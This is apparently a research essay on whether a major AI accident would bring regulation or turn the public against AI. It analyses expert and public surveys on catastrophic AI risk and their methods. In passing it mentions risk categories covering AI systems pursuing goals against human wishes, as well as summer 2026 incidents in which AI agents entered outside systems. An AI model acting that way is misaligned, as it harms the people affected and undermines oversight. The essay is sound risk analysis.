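The weaker claim that disasters speed up stalled regulation is easier to defend. For example, a bill to strengthen American drug law had been in trouble in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, and the following year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The approval system that Hinton wants to copy exists partly because of this disaster, which was small enough for the country to recover from.

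Open Forum's *Could Asimov’s laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) similarly suggests that an AI disaster may soon force people to realise, too late, that they should have agreed on shared rules. It points to the use of AI in Ukraine and Iran. If the disaster happened in a war, though, the countries that needed to agree might be fighting each other.

### Hasty or misdirected rules

Frightened politicians may pass bad laws. They might ban the kind of system that failed and ignore a more dangerous kind, or regulate the industry that suffered the damage. If an accident stopped payments for a week, for example, a government could order banks to hold more cash and keep better backups. Those rules would be sensible but would do nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic.

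Thalidomide is an awkward precedent for this view. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market, so the existing safety law had largely worked. Congress tightened the law after the scandal anyway, and the best-known change, in 1962, required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. Thalidomide would have met that requirement, because it was an effective sedative whose danger was to unborn children.

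The best reply is that politicians in a hurry usually turn to a plan that somebody has already written. This is a reason to work out licensing schemes like Russell's and Hinton's now, before politicians want them. It is only a partial answer, because the AI companies are preparing their own proposals for the same moment and have more money to promote them. People who fear extinction can also reply that even a badly designed law, such as a crude two-year ban on larger models, might give safety researchers more time. People who think the risk is small would object that the same ban would mean two years of lost medicines and economic growth.

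### Blame for a user or a rival country

Most of the disasters that Russell and Hinton describe could involve a human attacker. The attacker might then take most of the blame, as with the hack that Wooldridge imagined.

Governments can punish an attacker and also regulate the tool used in the attack. The United States blamed al-Qaeda for the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it also required stronger cockpit doors and took over passenger screening. An AI company that had sold its model to an attacker would struggle to argue that the model was irrelevant.

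A disaster blamed on a rival country might not bring regulation. If Americans believed that China had used AI to cut off their electricity, many would want better AI weapons and fewer limits on the companies that make them, which would speed up the race that Russell's executive hoped a disaster would stop.

The response to Chernobyl gives some hope. Within five months of the explosion, the United States and the Soviet Union had both signed a convention that requires countries to warn their neighbours about nuclear accidents. Russell also argues that every country loses if AI systems become uncontrollable, which gives rivals a shared reason for restraint. These arguments are fairly convincing for an accident but much less so for an attack. The Soviet Union had damaged itself and its neighbours by mistake, so the United States did not have to forgive an act of war before signing.

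### A disaster that changes nothing

There may also be no new rules at all. Hinton compared the summer's incidents to Three Mile Island, where nobody died but after which American regulators tightened safety rules. If the comparison holds, AI has already had an accident serious enough to bring new rules, yet in October the planners in the Axios report still expected no regulation to pass before a disaster.

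People who hold this view can reply that the summer's incidents were too small and too technical to bring regulation. They mainly troubled the companies and agencies whose systems the agents entered, and most people could ignore them. A week without wages or card payments would affect most people directly, and members of Congress would hear from many of their voters. This is plausible, but it requires a disaster large enough to frighten the public and small enough for the world to recover. Nobody can choose the size of such a disaster, and an engineered virus that was supposed to kill thousands could kill hundreds of millions.

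The belief can also do harm before any disaster. An executive who is sure that only governments can stop the race, and that they will act only after a catastrophe, has an excuse to do nothing in the meantime. Russell defends such executives by saying that their boards would replace anyone who slowed down. Boards may do that to an executive who leaves the race, but asking for regulation is much less risky, since a law would bind competitors too. In February 2026 Russell said that only one chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had said publicly what the others had told him in private.

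## Two expert surveys on the chance of a large catastrophe

No published survey appears to have asked AI experts whether an accident would discredit AI. The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers about extinction, and a University College London survey asked them about their worries more generally. Two other surveys, from 2022 and 2026, asked about disasters short of extinction. Both cover only the first part of the fear, that a large accident will happen, although the 2022 survey also asked about a collapse in funding.

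### Language researchers in 2022

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language, and today's chatbots grew out of it. In May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT appeared, a group based mainly at New York University and the University of Washington surveyed NLP researchers on the field's most disputed questions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 480 people completed the survey. The analysis covers the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main journals and conferences in the previous three years, roughly 5% of the about 6,300 people who had done so.

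The group advertised on Twitter, in chat groups, and through the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. They also wrote to senior authors, handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin, and promised to give $10 to charity for each reply. Twitter brought in the most respondents (37%). The sample overrepresented Americans (58%, compared with 35% of ACL members) and underrepresented researchers in China (3%, compared with 9%). If Chinese researchers are as hopeful about AI as the Chinese public is, a more balanced sample might have been somewhat less worried.

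A response rate of 5% is very low, but the survey had more than thirty questions, on topics from anonymous peer review to the carbon footprint of large models, so people worried about AI disasters had no special reason to fill it in. The distortion described earlier, in which worried people reply more often, is therefore probably smaller here than in a survey advertised as being about risk.

One statement was that it is "plausible that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause ..." this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority (53%).

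The 36% includes people who agreed only weakly. The survey had no neutral option, and the instructions told anyone with even a slight leaning to choose a side. A researcher could reasonably agree that such a catastrophe was "plausible" whether they put its chance at 1% or 50%. The figure therefore measures how many researchers did not rule out an enormous disaster, not how likely they thought one was.

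However, some respondents complained that the comparison with nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That's reasonable, and it matters here because a Chernobyl moment requires a much smaller event. A researcher who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war absurd could still expect AI to black out a city.

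The wording also seems to leave out some disasters people in the industry now talk about. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help design a virus, for example, the terrorist would make the important decisions. Some respondents objected to the word "decisions" because they thought everything an AI system does results from human choices.

Respondents also guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their average guess for the statement on catastrophe was 37%, which was almost exactly right. But they guessed that 47% would agree that bigger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in NLP, and only 17% did. Researchers' impressions of what their field thinks can therefore be accurate or badly wrong, and Stephen Casper's estimate of "almost everyone" could be either.

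Stanford's AI Index, a yearly collection of data about AI, only reported the survey's results, but some press coverage gave the impression that Stanford had conducted the survey. Futurism, for example, credited the figures to a Stanford report. It also wrongly presented them as the views of the AI industry, although 73% of the respondents worked in academia and 22% in industry. IFLScience correctly described the respondents as researchers with at least two recent publications in computational linguistics.

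### Catastrophe and an "NLP winter"

The same survey included two statements about a coming "NLP winter", which the researchers defined as a fall of at least 50% from the peak in funding and jobs for NLP research and development. In total, 30% agreed or weakly agreed that one would come within ten years, and 62% that one would come within thirty. Only 7% chose "agree" rather than "weakly agree" for the ten-year statement.

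Neither statement gives a cause for the winter, so these figures and the 36% don't together show that many researchers expect a disaster followed by a collapse. Michael and colleagues don't mention an accident among their possible explanations. They suggest that progress might stall, that a few rich companies might monopolise the research, or that NLP might merge with the rest of AI, in which case an NLP winter could arrive in the middle of an AI boom.

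Even the number of people who held both beliefs is uncertain. If a share *a* of a group agrees with one statement and a share *b* agrees with another, the share that agrees with both must lie between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*). The upper limit holds because the overlap can't be bigger than the smaller share. The lower limit holds because the two shares can't total more than 100% unless some people agree with both statements. If 70% agree with one and 60% with the other, the total is 130%, so at least 30% must agree with both.

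For a winter within ten years, *a* is 0.30 and *b* is 0.36. They add up to less than 1, so the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 0.30. The calculation for thirty years is similar:

| NLP winter expected | Share who agreed | Smallest possible overlap with the 36% | Largest possible overlap | Overlap if the answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 30% | 0% | 30% | 11% |
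| Within 30 years | 62% | 0% | 36% | 22% |

The headline figures are therefore consistent with nobody holding both beliefs, and also with everyone who expected a winter within ten years finding a catastrophe plausible. (The percentages leave out people who took no side, and more people than usual said they knew too little to answer about the winter, so these limits are slightly rough.)

The paper doesn't report the actual overlap, and the researchers promised respondents not to release individual answers. The peer-reviewed version, by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), points readers to an online tool for exploring the results, which might show the overlap.

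The published correlations do narrow the range. A correlation of 0 means that answers to two questions are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Michael and colleagues list the twenty strongest correlations between questions from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which is 0.28. None of them pairs the catastrophe question with either winter question, so any correlation between those questions, positive or negative, can't be much stronger than 0.28.

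If shares *a* and *b* of respondents say yes to two yes-or-no questions, and the answers have a correlation of *r*, the share saying yes to both is *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*)). Values of *r* from −0.28 to 0.28 give an overlap of about 5% to 17% for the ten-year winter and about 16% to 29% for the thirty-year one. These are approximations, because the published correlations use the full scale from disagree to agree. Still, researchers who thought a catastrophe plausible seem to have been about as likely as others to expect a winter. If many of them had expected a disaster to ruin the field, the two answers should have gone together more closely.

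The paper does print the overlap for another pair of questions, and it is more useful for the discrediting fear. Asked whether NLP research would have a positive effect on the world in future, 87% agreed. And 23% of respondents agreed both with that and with the statement about catastrophe. (The formula gives 23% as the smallest possible overlap, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the printed figure seems to include people who took no side.)

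So nearly a quarter of these researchers thought both that AI could plausibly cause an enormous disaster and that their own part of AI would do more good than harm. They would presumably see a stall as a loss, which is the fourth claim in the discrediting fear. Nobody asked them whether the public would blame AI as a whole or whether support would then fall.

### Risk specialists in 2026

The second survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is much more recent and gives probabilities. It asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The main researchers work at MIT FutureTech and at the University of Queensland. An Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no say in the results. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes the study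 as a working paper, so the details may still change.

They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The questions covered the following five years, up to late 2030.

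To qualify, people needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or AI policy, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Almost all participants (269) had at least two years' experience working on AI risk. The researchers recruited from their own database of authors and conference attendees, recommendations from other participants, professional contacts, and a public self-nomination form. They invited 826 people by the first two routes, and 163 of them took part. This suggests that around 109 participants, or 40% of the panel, came through contacts or the form.

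The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) says the panel came from across the AI industry, academia, government and the community. This is true, but only nine members reported working for a leading AI company, compared with 102 at universities. The panel also overlaps with the people who give the warnings. Casper, for instance, is one of the paper's co-authors, many of whom served on the panel.

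People who study AI risk for a living probably know more about it than the average language researcher, but they also chose the subject, often because it worried them, so their estimates may be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a proven record of accurate forecasting do. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the estimates for cyberattacks came from specialists in cyberattacks and weapons.

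### What counted as catastrophic

For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The scale described ten types of harm at every level. Three of them give a good idea of the top end:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Damage to infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
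| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities lose power, or a whole country loses the internet |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Several countries lose power |

The scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it when they realised that some of the risks already caused more damage than that every year.

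An event could count as catastrophic without killing anyone if it caused the loss of $100 billion, the global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. The study's 20% chance of catastrophe is therefore not a 20% chance of a million deaths.

The accidents that people compare with an AI disaster mostly fall below the study's top level, "catastrophic". The Hindenburg killed 36 people, which makes it "substantial". Three Mile Island killed nobody and cost about a billion dollars to clean up, so it was "severe" at most. Chernobyl would be "severe" by any mainstream estimate of its death toll, but its cost may have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, which would make it catastrophic. An AI accident could therefore turn the public against AI without counting as a catastrophe in this study. The week-long failure of the financial system that Geoffrey Hinton describes would probably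 count on cost alone, but his "massive brownout" might not.

### The probabilities

The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make reasonable efforts that are worth the cost. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the second description vague, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another a licensing system.

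Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% average probability of catastrophic harm within five years. These five were among the highest:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
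| Competition between AI developers or between countries | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

These figures are averages of the experts' probabilities, so 21.5% does not mean that about a fifth of the panel expected a catastrophe. The average would be 21.5% if every expert had said 21.5%, or if a quarter had said 80% and the rest 2%. Saeri and colleagues say that the panel disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the actual spread of answers was probably somewhere between these two cases. The 36% from 2022 is a share of the experts surveyed, so 21.5% can't be read as an update of it.

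The study can be compared roughly with the forecasts from 2026. Spread evenly over the five years, the 21.5% would be a bit under 5% a year, or between 5% and 6% over the fourteen months in which Hinton expects a Chernobyl-like AI accident. Hinton spoke as though the accident were nearly certain. Part of the difference is that he has a smaller event in mind, and part may be that the panel answered before the summer's incidents. Even so, the panel was chosen for its work on AI risk, and its average estimate was far below his. Risk specialists in late 2025 don't seem to have agreed that a major incident was likely within a year.

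Outside forecasts are of limited help in checking the numbers. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that standard is so loose that 20% and 2% would count as agreeing.

### Why the probabilities can't be added

The probabilities of the eighteen risks can't be added to get an overall chance of catastrophe, as Saeri and colleagues note, because many of the risks can occur together. If someone used AI to help make a biological weapon, the same disaster would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. At 10% or more each, the eighteen probabilities would add up to at least 180%, and a probability can't exceed 100%.

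For those two risks alone, at 21.5% and 21.0%, the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how much they overlap. It would be 21.5% if every catastrophe of the less likely kind were also one of the other kind, 42.5% if the two never coincided, and about 38% if they were independent, since the chance of avoiding both would then be 0.785 × 0.79.

If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they all depended on the same underlying event, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated and did not ask about the combined probability. No one could work it out reliably from the averages, because different experts rated different risks.

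### Expected harm and expected backlash

Of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigation, only two could easily produce a Chernobyl moment. Concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment would mostly do their damage gradually, so they might make people resent AI, but not because of a single accident. Weapons and cyberattacks could cause a sudden disaster, but the study's definition requires someone to use AI deliberately to cause it, so people might blame the attacker. The dangerous capabilities category is the closest match because it includes accidents and AI systems acting against human wishes, though it also includes misuse.

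The financial threshold makes this problem worse. Enough frauds of a few thousand dollars each could add up to more than $100 billion over five years without producing a Chernobyl moment.

More fundamentally, the study measures expected harm, and its design almost entirely leaves out a backlash. None of the 24 risks is a loss of public confidence in AI, so experts who worried most about that could not choose it. Each of the 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, and 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular answer. The business-as-usual scenario also assumes that governments and companies add no new safeguards for five years, whatever happens, but a real Chernobyl moment would lead them to add some within weeks.

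The nearest thing to evidence on backlash comes from separate questions about who is vulnerable to each risk. The experts typically rated AI developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to the developers' exposure to lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation. This suggests that the experts expected developers to face some consequences when AI causes harm.

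The experts rated the companies that supply data and computing power as only minimally vulnerable to most risks. But if a disaster stalled AI, those companies would be among the biggest losers, with half-built data centres and nobody to rent them. The low rating is some evidence that the experts weren't thinking of a stall, but it is weak evidence, because they were asked about the risks themselves and could answer without considering what the public would do after a disaster.

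## What AI researchers say worries them most

In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers could name anything, including an accident that ruined their field's reputation, whereas the surveys in the previous section asked about disasters that their designers had described.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) listed 165,226 people who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed the survey to 99,516 of these people, chosen at random, and offered no payment. They analysed 4,260 replies, 3,718 of which answered the open question. A quarter of the respondents who named a country worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and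 8% in China. About 77% worked at universities or research organisations.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 people, or 5.3% of those invited, finished it. The invitation came from social scientists who study responsibility and the public's role in technology, so it may have appealed most to researchers who already think about AI's effects on society. It is hard to say whether these researchers worry more or less than others about a large accident.

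### The answers

The team tried sorting the answers with software, found the results unhelpful, and sorted them by hand into 51 categories. One answer could go into as many as three. These are the most common worries, followed by the others closest to the subject of a Chernobyl moment:

| Worry | Share of answers | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 |
| Misuse | 9.9% | 368 |
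| Misinformation | 8.8% | 327 |
| Jobs | 7.1% | 264 |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | 201 |
| Hype | 5.1% | 190 |
| Regulation | 4.0% | 149 |
| Performance (errors and unreliability) | 4.0% | 149 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | 59 |
| Slowing progress | 1.0% | 37 |

No single worry dominates. Existential risk ranks sixteenth, at 3.4%, and the category includes any fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm". It could therefore include someone who feared a disaster that would kill a million people but not cause extinction.

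Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Most of the accidents that Russell and Hinton describe would belong in this group, since they could involve a human attacker. But Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific use. A researcher who wrote "misuse" might have meant an attack on the power grid or students cheating in exams.

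The boundaries between categories are also blurred. The team defined misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, as opposed to deliberate harm, yet their example of it is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands". Karanam accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Small differences between categories, such as the one between malicious use and misuse, therefore mean very little.

### No category for a discredited field

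None of the published categories is for an accident that discredits AI, but several cover part of that fear, and the printed examples give some idea of what people meant.

Slowing progress is the category nearest to the third and fourth claims in the discrediting fear, that AI would stall and that this would be a loss. About 37 people raised it, fewer than the 1.4% who said that nothing about AI worried them. The example answer is that development may stall "after some years", with no cause given, so it could equally be about an AI winter following disappointing results.

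The regulation category includes people who want more regulation and people who want less. Its example is a complaint about badly designed policy "resulting from hype and misconceptions". Just Security has a similar worry about restrictive rules, but as the result of a disaster rather than hype.

The closest match to public hostility appears among the worries about hype. One researcher complained that people either overhype AI or "see it as an evil in and of itself", as though they lived in a science-fiction film. This researcher shared the second part of the fear, that people would condemn AI as a whole, but seems to blame films and ignorance and does not mention an accident.

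Even if every answer under public understanding, hype, regulation and slowing progress had been about a backlash, the total would be at most 15.5%. The real number must be far smaller, because the examples show that these categories include many other complaints.

Some answers about a discrediting accident may have been counted in other categories. An answer saying that one bad self-driving crash could finish the field, for example, might be under performance or under risks in specific applications. The published table, which has 50 rows, also leaves out one category, presumably for answers that fitted nowhere else, and its size is unknown. Still, the smallest category in the table, a lack of public participation, holds only 0.1% of the answers, or about four people, so the team would probably have made a category for a discrediting accident if dozens of people had clearly described that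 fear.

The team's fuller report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists thirteen findings, none of which concerns a backlash or a loss of trust after an accident. The centre released the report without the individual answers, so outsiders can't search that release for words like "accident" or "Chernobyl".

### What one answer can show

The survey is fairly good evidence that few AI researchers in 2024 ranked an accident that turns the public against AI as their top worry, but it provides very little evidence of how many worried about one at all.

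An open-ended question that asks researchers for their greatest worry counts only those who rank a given fear first. If 1% name it, the fear could be shared by 1% of researchers, all of whom rank it first; by 10%, of whom one in ten rank it first; or by half, of whom one in fifty do. The answers alone are not enough to tell which is true.

The same survey provides a rough check, because it also included a closed question. Respondents saw a list of ways in which AI could harm people's lives and ticked as many as they agreed with. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, nearly nine times the 8.8% who named misinformation in the open question. And 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, about sixteen times the 4.0% who named privacy. If existential risk followed the same pattern, 3.4% in the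 open question would correspond to somewhere between 30% and 55% on a list. (This is an illustration, not an estimate. Ticking a box takes less conviction than writing an answer, and the ratio could be quite different for a more unusual worry.)

Questions that allow a few choices produce figures in between. Saeri and colleagues let their panel of risk specialists pick up to three concerns from 24, and 22.1% picked disinformation. The share of experts "worried about disinformation" is about 9%, 22% or 77%, depending mostly on how many concerns each person could give and partly on who was asked.

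Karanam's article therefore goes too far in its title, which says the survey "suggests" that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. Researchers could be concerned about it but more concerned about something else. Karanam does add that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

People don't necessarily worry most about what they expect to do the most damage, either. Saeri and colleagues' panel ranked overreliance on AI and its unsafe use eighth among their concerns, but the specialists who rated severity ranked it twentieth. People may worry most about what they see every day, which for a university researcher is far more likely to be students misusing chatbots than a disaster like Chernobyl.

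### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though the UCL survey left the definition to respondents. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither.

Among respondents who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who thought it inevitable were less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%). Both gaps are much too large to be chance in a survey of this size. They also make sense, since people who are sure AGI will arrive have a reason to fear what it might do, and those who doubt it will hear most talk of AGI as exaggeration.

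Doubters and believers could each come to something like the discrediting fear for different reasons. The doubters might expect inflated promises to end in a collapse of confidence, with or without an accident. The believers have more to lose from a stall, because they were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and, Tech Brew reports, tended to see more benefits. The believers were also the group most worried about existential risk, but the members with that worry may well not be the ones who want speed, since 95% of believers named some other worry.

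Across the whole sample, 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% did not. This is only weak evidence about whether researchers would see a stall in AI development as a loss, since a researcher can oppose maximum speed and still be horrified by the thought of AI being abandoned after an accident, as airships were.

### Researchers and the public

In the UCL team's survey, 54% of AI researchers said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, 28% said the risks are greater. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from all over the world and answered a year later, but the team found that researchers in Britain did not differ much from the rest.

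The British public and researchers disagree mainly about AI's benefits. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. This gives some support to the fear that an accident would discredit AI, because people forgive accidents more easily in a technology they value. Most researchers see benefits in AI, so they would have a reason to regret a backlash.

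In the same survey, two-thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the real world. If the public took this view after an accident, it would blame a company rather than AI as a whole. But researchers may not expect the public to make that distinction. They tended to attribute public distrust to ignorance, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, and those who worked at companies were more likely than others to say that people worry too much about AI's risks.

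An earlier American survey gives a better idea of how many scientists see both serious risks and serious benefits. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published its results in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) describes the fieldwork. In March and April 2022, Bao contacted 29,655 people at American institutions who had written AI papers, and 2,352 completed most of the survey. They rated the likelihood of five benefits and five risks from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Bao compared their ratings with those of a 2020 sample of the American public.

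The scientists and the public rated most of the risks almost identically. The average rating for AI giving some people too much power, for example, was 5.2 among scientists and 5.1 among the public. The scientists rated the benefits higher than the public did, with an average of 5.3 for improving people's health, compared with 4.0 among the public.

O'Donovan and colleagues then grouped people statistically by the pattern of their answers. The "ambivalent" group, who saw high risks and high benefits, included 40.9% of the scientists and 21.2% of the public. The positive group included 20.6% of the scientists and 4.4% of the public, and the sceptical group included 9.5% of the scientists and 25.3% of the public.

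The 40.9% of scientists who are ambivalent expect AI to do harm and would also be sorry to lose it, so they could fear an accident that discredits AI without contradicting their other views. The 2022 survey of language researchers also suggested that a large minority could hold this fear. But Bao's survey didn't measure how many scientists do. None of the five risks it covered is an accident, and all of them could happen gradually: greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, lost jobs, and a change in what it means to be human. It also didn't ask how people would respond.

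### A "normal" technology

The UCL survey is more than two years old. Tech Brew pointed out in 2025 that it came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It also came two years before the incidents of summer 2026, so researchers asked the same question today would probably mention accidents more often. It is harder to guess whether they would also mention a loss of confidence more often.

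The sample has a second weakness as a measure of this fear. Anyone who had posted a single paper in one of four fields could be included, even social scientists and people who use AI as a tool in other sciences. The sample leans heavily towards universities, so the executives in the Axios report, and the company staff who would know most about near misses, can have had little influence on the figures. The survey was conducted only in English.

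O'Donovan and colleagues criticise surveys that ask for the probability of extinction. They say their own results show researchers treating AI as a "normal" technology, meaning that researchers worry mostly about how people use AI and the harm that follows, and much less about a future superintelligence. The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices have made extreme promises and threats seem more typical of the field than they are.

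That is a reasonable warning about the statements by executives and famous professors. The survey supports the conclusion only in part, though. About half of the respondents also thought AGI inevitable, which isn't how people usually talk about a normal technology. (They may have thought it was a long way off, because the question gave no date. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, of 475 members of an AI association, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.)

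A normal technology can still have an accident that turns the public against it, as airships did with the Hindenburg and nuclear power did with Chernobyl. Wooldridge thinks talk of existential risk is overdone, but he still fears a similar accident with AI.

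## What the public fears from AI

No pollster appears to have asked people whether a major AI accident would change their support for AI. The nearest question is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause, by the end of 2050, an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The public put the chance at 35%, the median expert at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%.

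The public was the calmest of the three groups, which is odd given how worried Americans say they are in ordinary polls. This is probably partly because the institute asked for a probability, while most pollsters ask about feelings. The experts and superforecasters may also have found it easier to imagine how an accident would happen. They most often expected it to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and someone who knows AI mainly as a chatbot has little reason to think of either.

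The threshold is lower than those in the expert surveys, but the Hindenburg, the R101 and Three Mile Island would still not have met it. Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event ever happened, there was a 25% chance it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by the experts' median probability that it ever happens gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though medians can't strictly be multiplied in this way. Geoffrey Hinton, who expects his "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027, is far more pessimistic than the typical expert in this survey.

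The institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, but not what would follow an accident. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance of such a restriction by 2030. In their written reasons, some also expected smaller "warning events", which they presumably saw as welcome, to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

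Even a direct question about how people would react to a disaster might not be very informative. Respondents would have to imagine an event they had never experienced, and their answers would depend on the death toll and the culprit the pollster described. It is better to ask the same question before and after a real accident. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a survey designed for this purpose, which has measured American adults' support for AI continuously since April 2024.

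### The 2023 question about an accidental catastrophe

In July 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 American voters how likely it was that AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event". The AI Policy Institute, a think tank newly founded to campaign for caution about AI, commissioned the poll. Its announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, puts the share who believed AI could do this at 83% in the opening summary and 86% in the list of findings.

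The second number matches the detailed answers in AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue kept up to date until early 2024. 28% of voters said "extremely likely", 25% "very likely", 33% "somewhat likely" and 7% "not at all likely", so just over half gave one of the two stronger answers. Voters could choose from three answers that meant a catastrophe was likely but only one that meant it wasn't, so many who thought it a remote possibility probably chose "somewhat likely".

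The question also did not define "catastrophic" or give a date. It asked how likely it was that something *could* happen, which is not quite the same as how likely it is to happen. The 86% is reasonable evidence that most voters thought an AI disaster was possible, but that supports only part of the first claim in the discrediting fear.

The think tank was open about its aims, complaining in its announcement that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". This doesn't suggest that YouGov's data were wrong, but it is a reason to check the think tank's summary against the survey questions. For instance, the think tank reported that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. According to AI Impacts, voters were rating how concerned they were about this, and the 76% includes 33% who were only "somewhat concerned". Three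 years later, the 83% figure still appears in *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

An older survey shows that such numbers are weak evidence on their own. In 2018 GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, asked Americans how likely various global risks were to occur within ten years. GovAI's *Appendix B* defines a global risk as one that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's people. According to *Appendix C*, respondents rated "harmful consequences of AI" 45% likely on average, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of fifteen risks, while cyberattacks averaged 68%.

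But all fifteen averages were between 45% and 69%. People seem to have picked a number near the middle for almost any danger they were shown, so the order of the risks is more informative than the percentages. This would help explain why Americans in 2018 gave enormous harm within ten years a 45% chance, while the public in 2026 gave a far smaller event only a 35% chance over a much longer period.

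### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Days later Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Pollsters soon asked Americans about these events, so their results may reflect unusually high anxiety that month.

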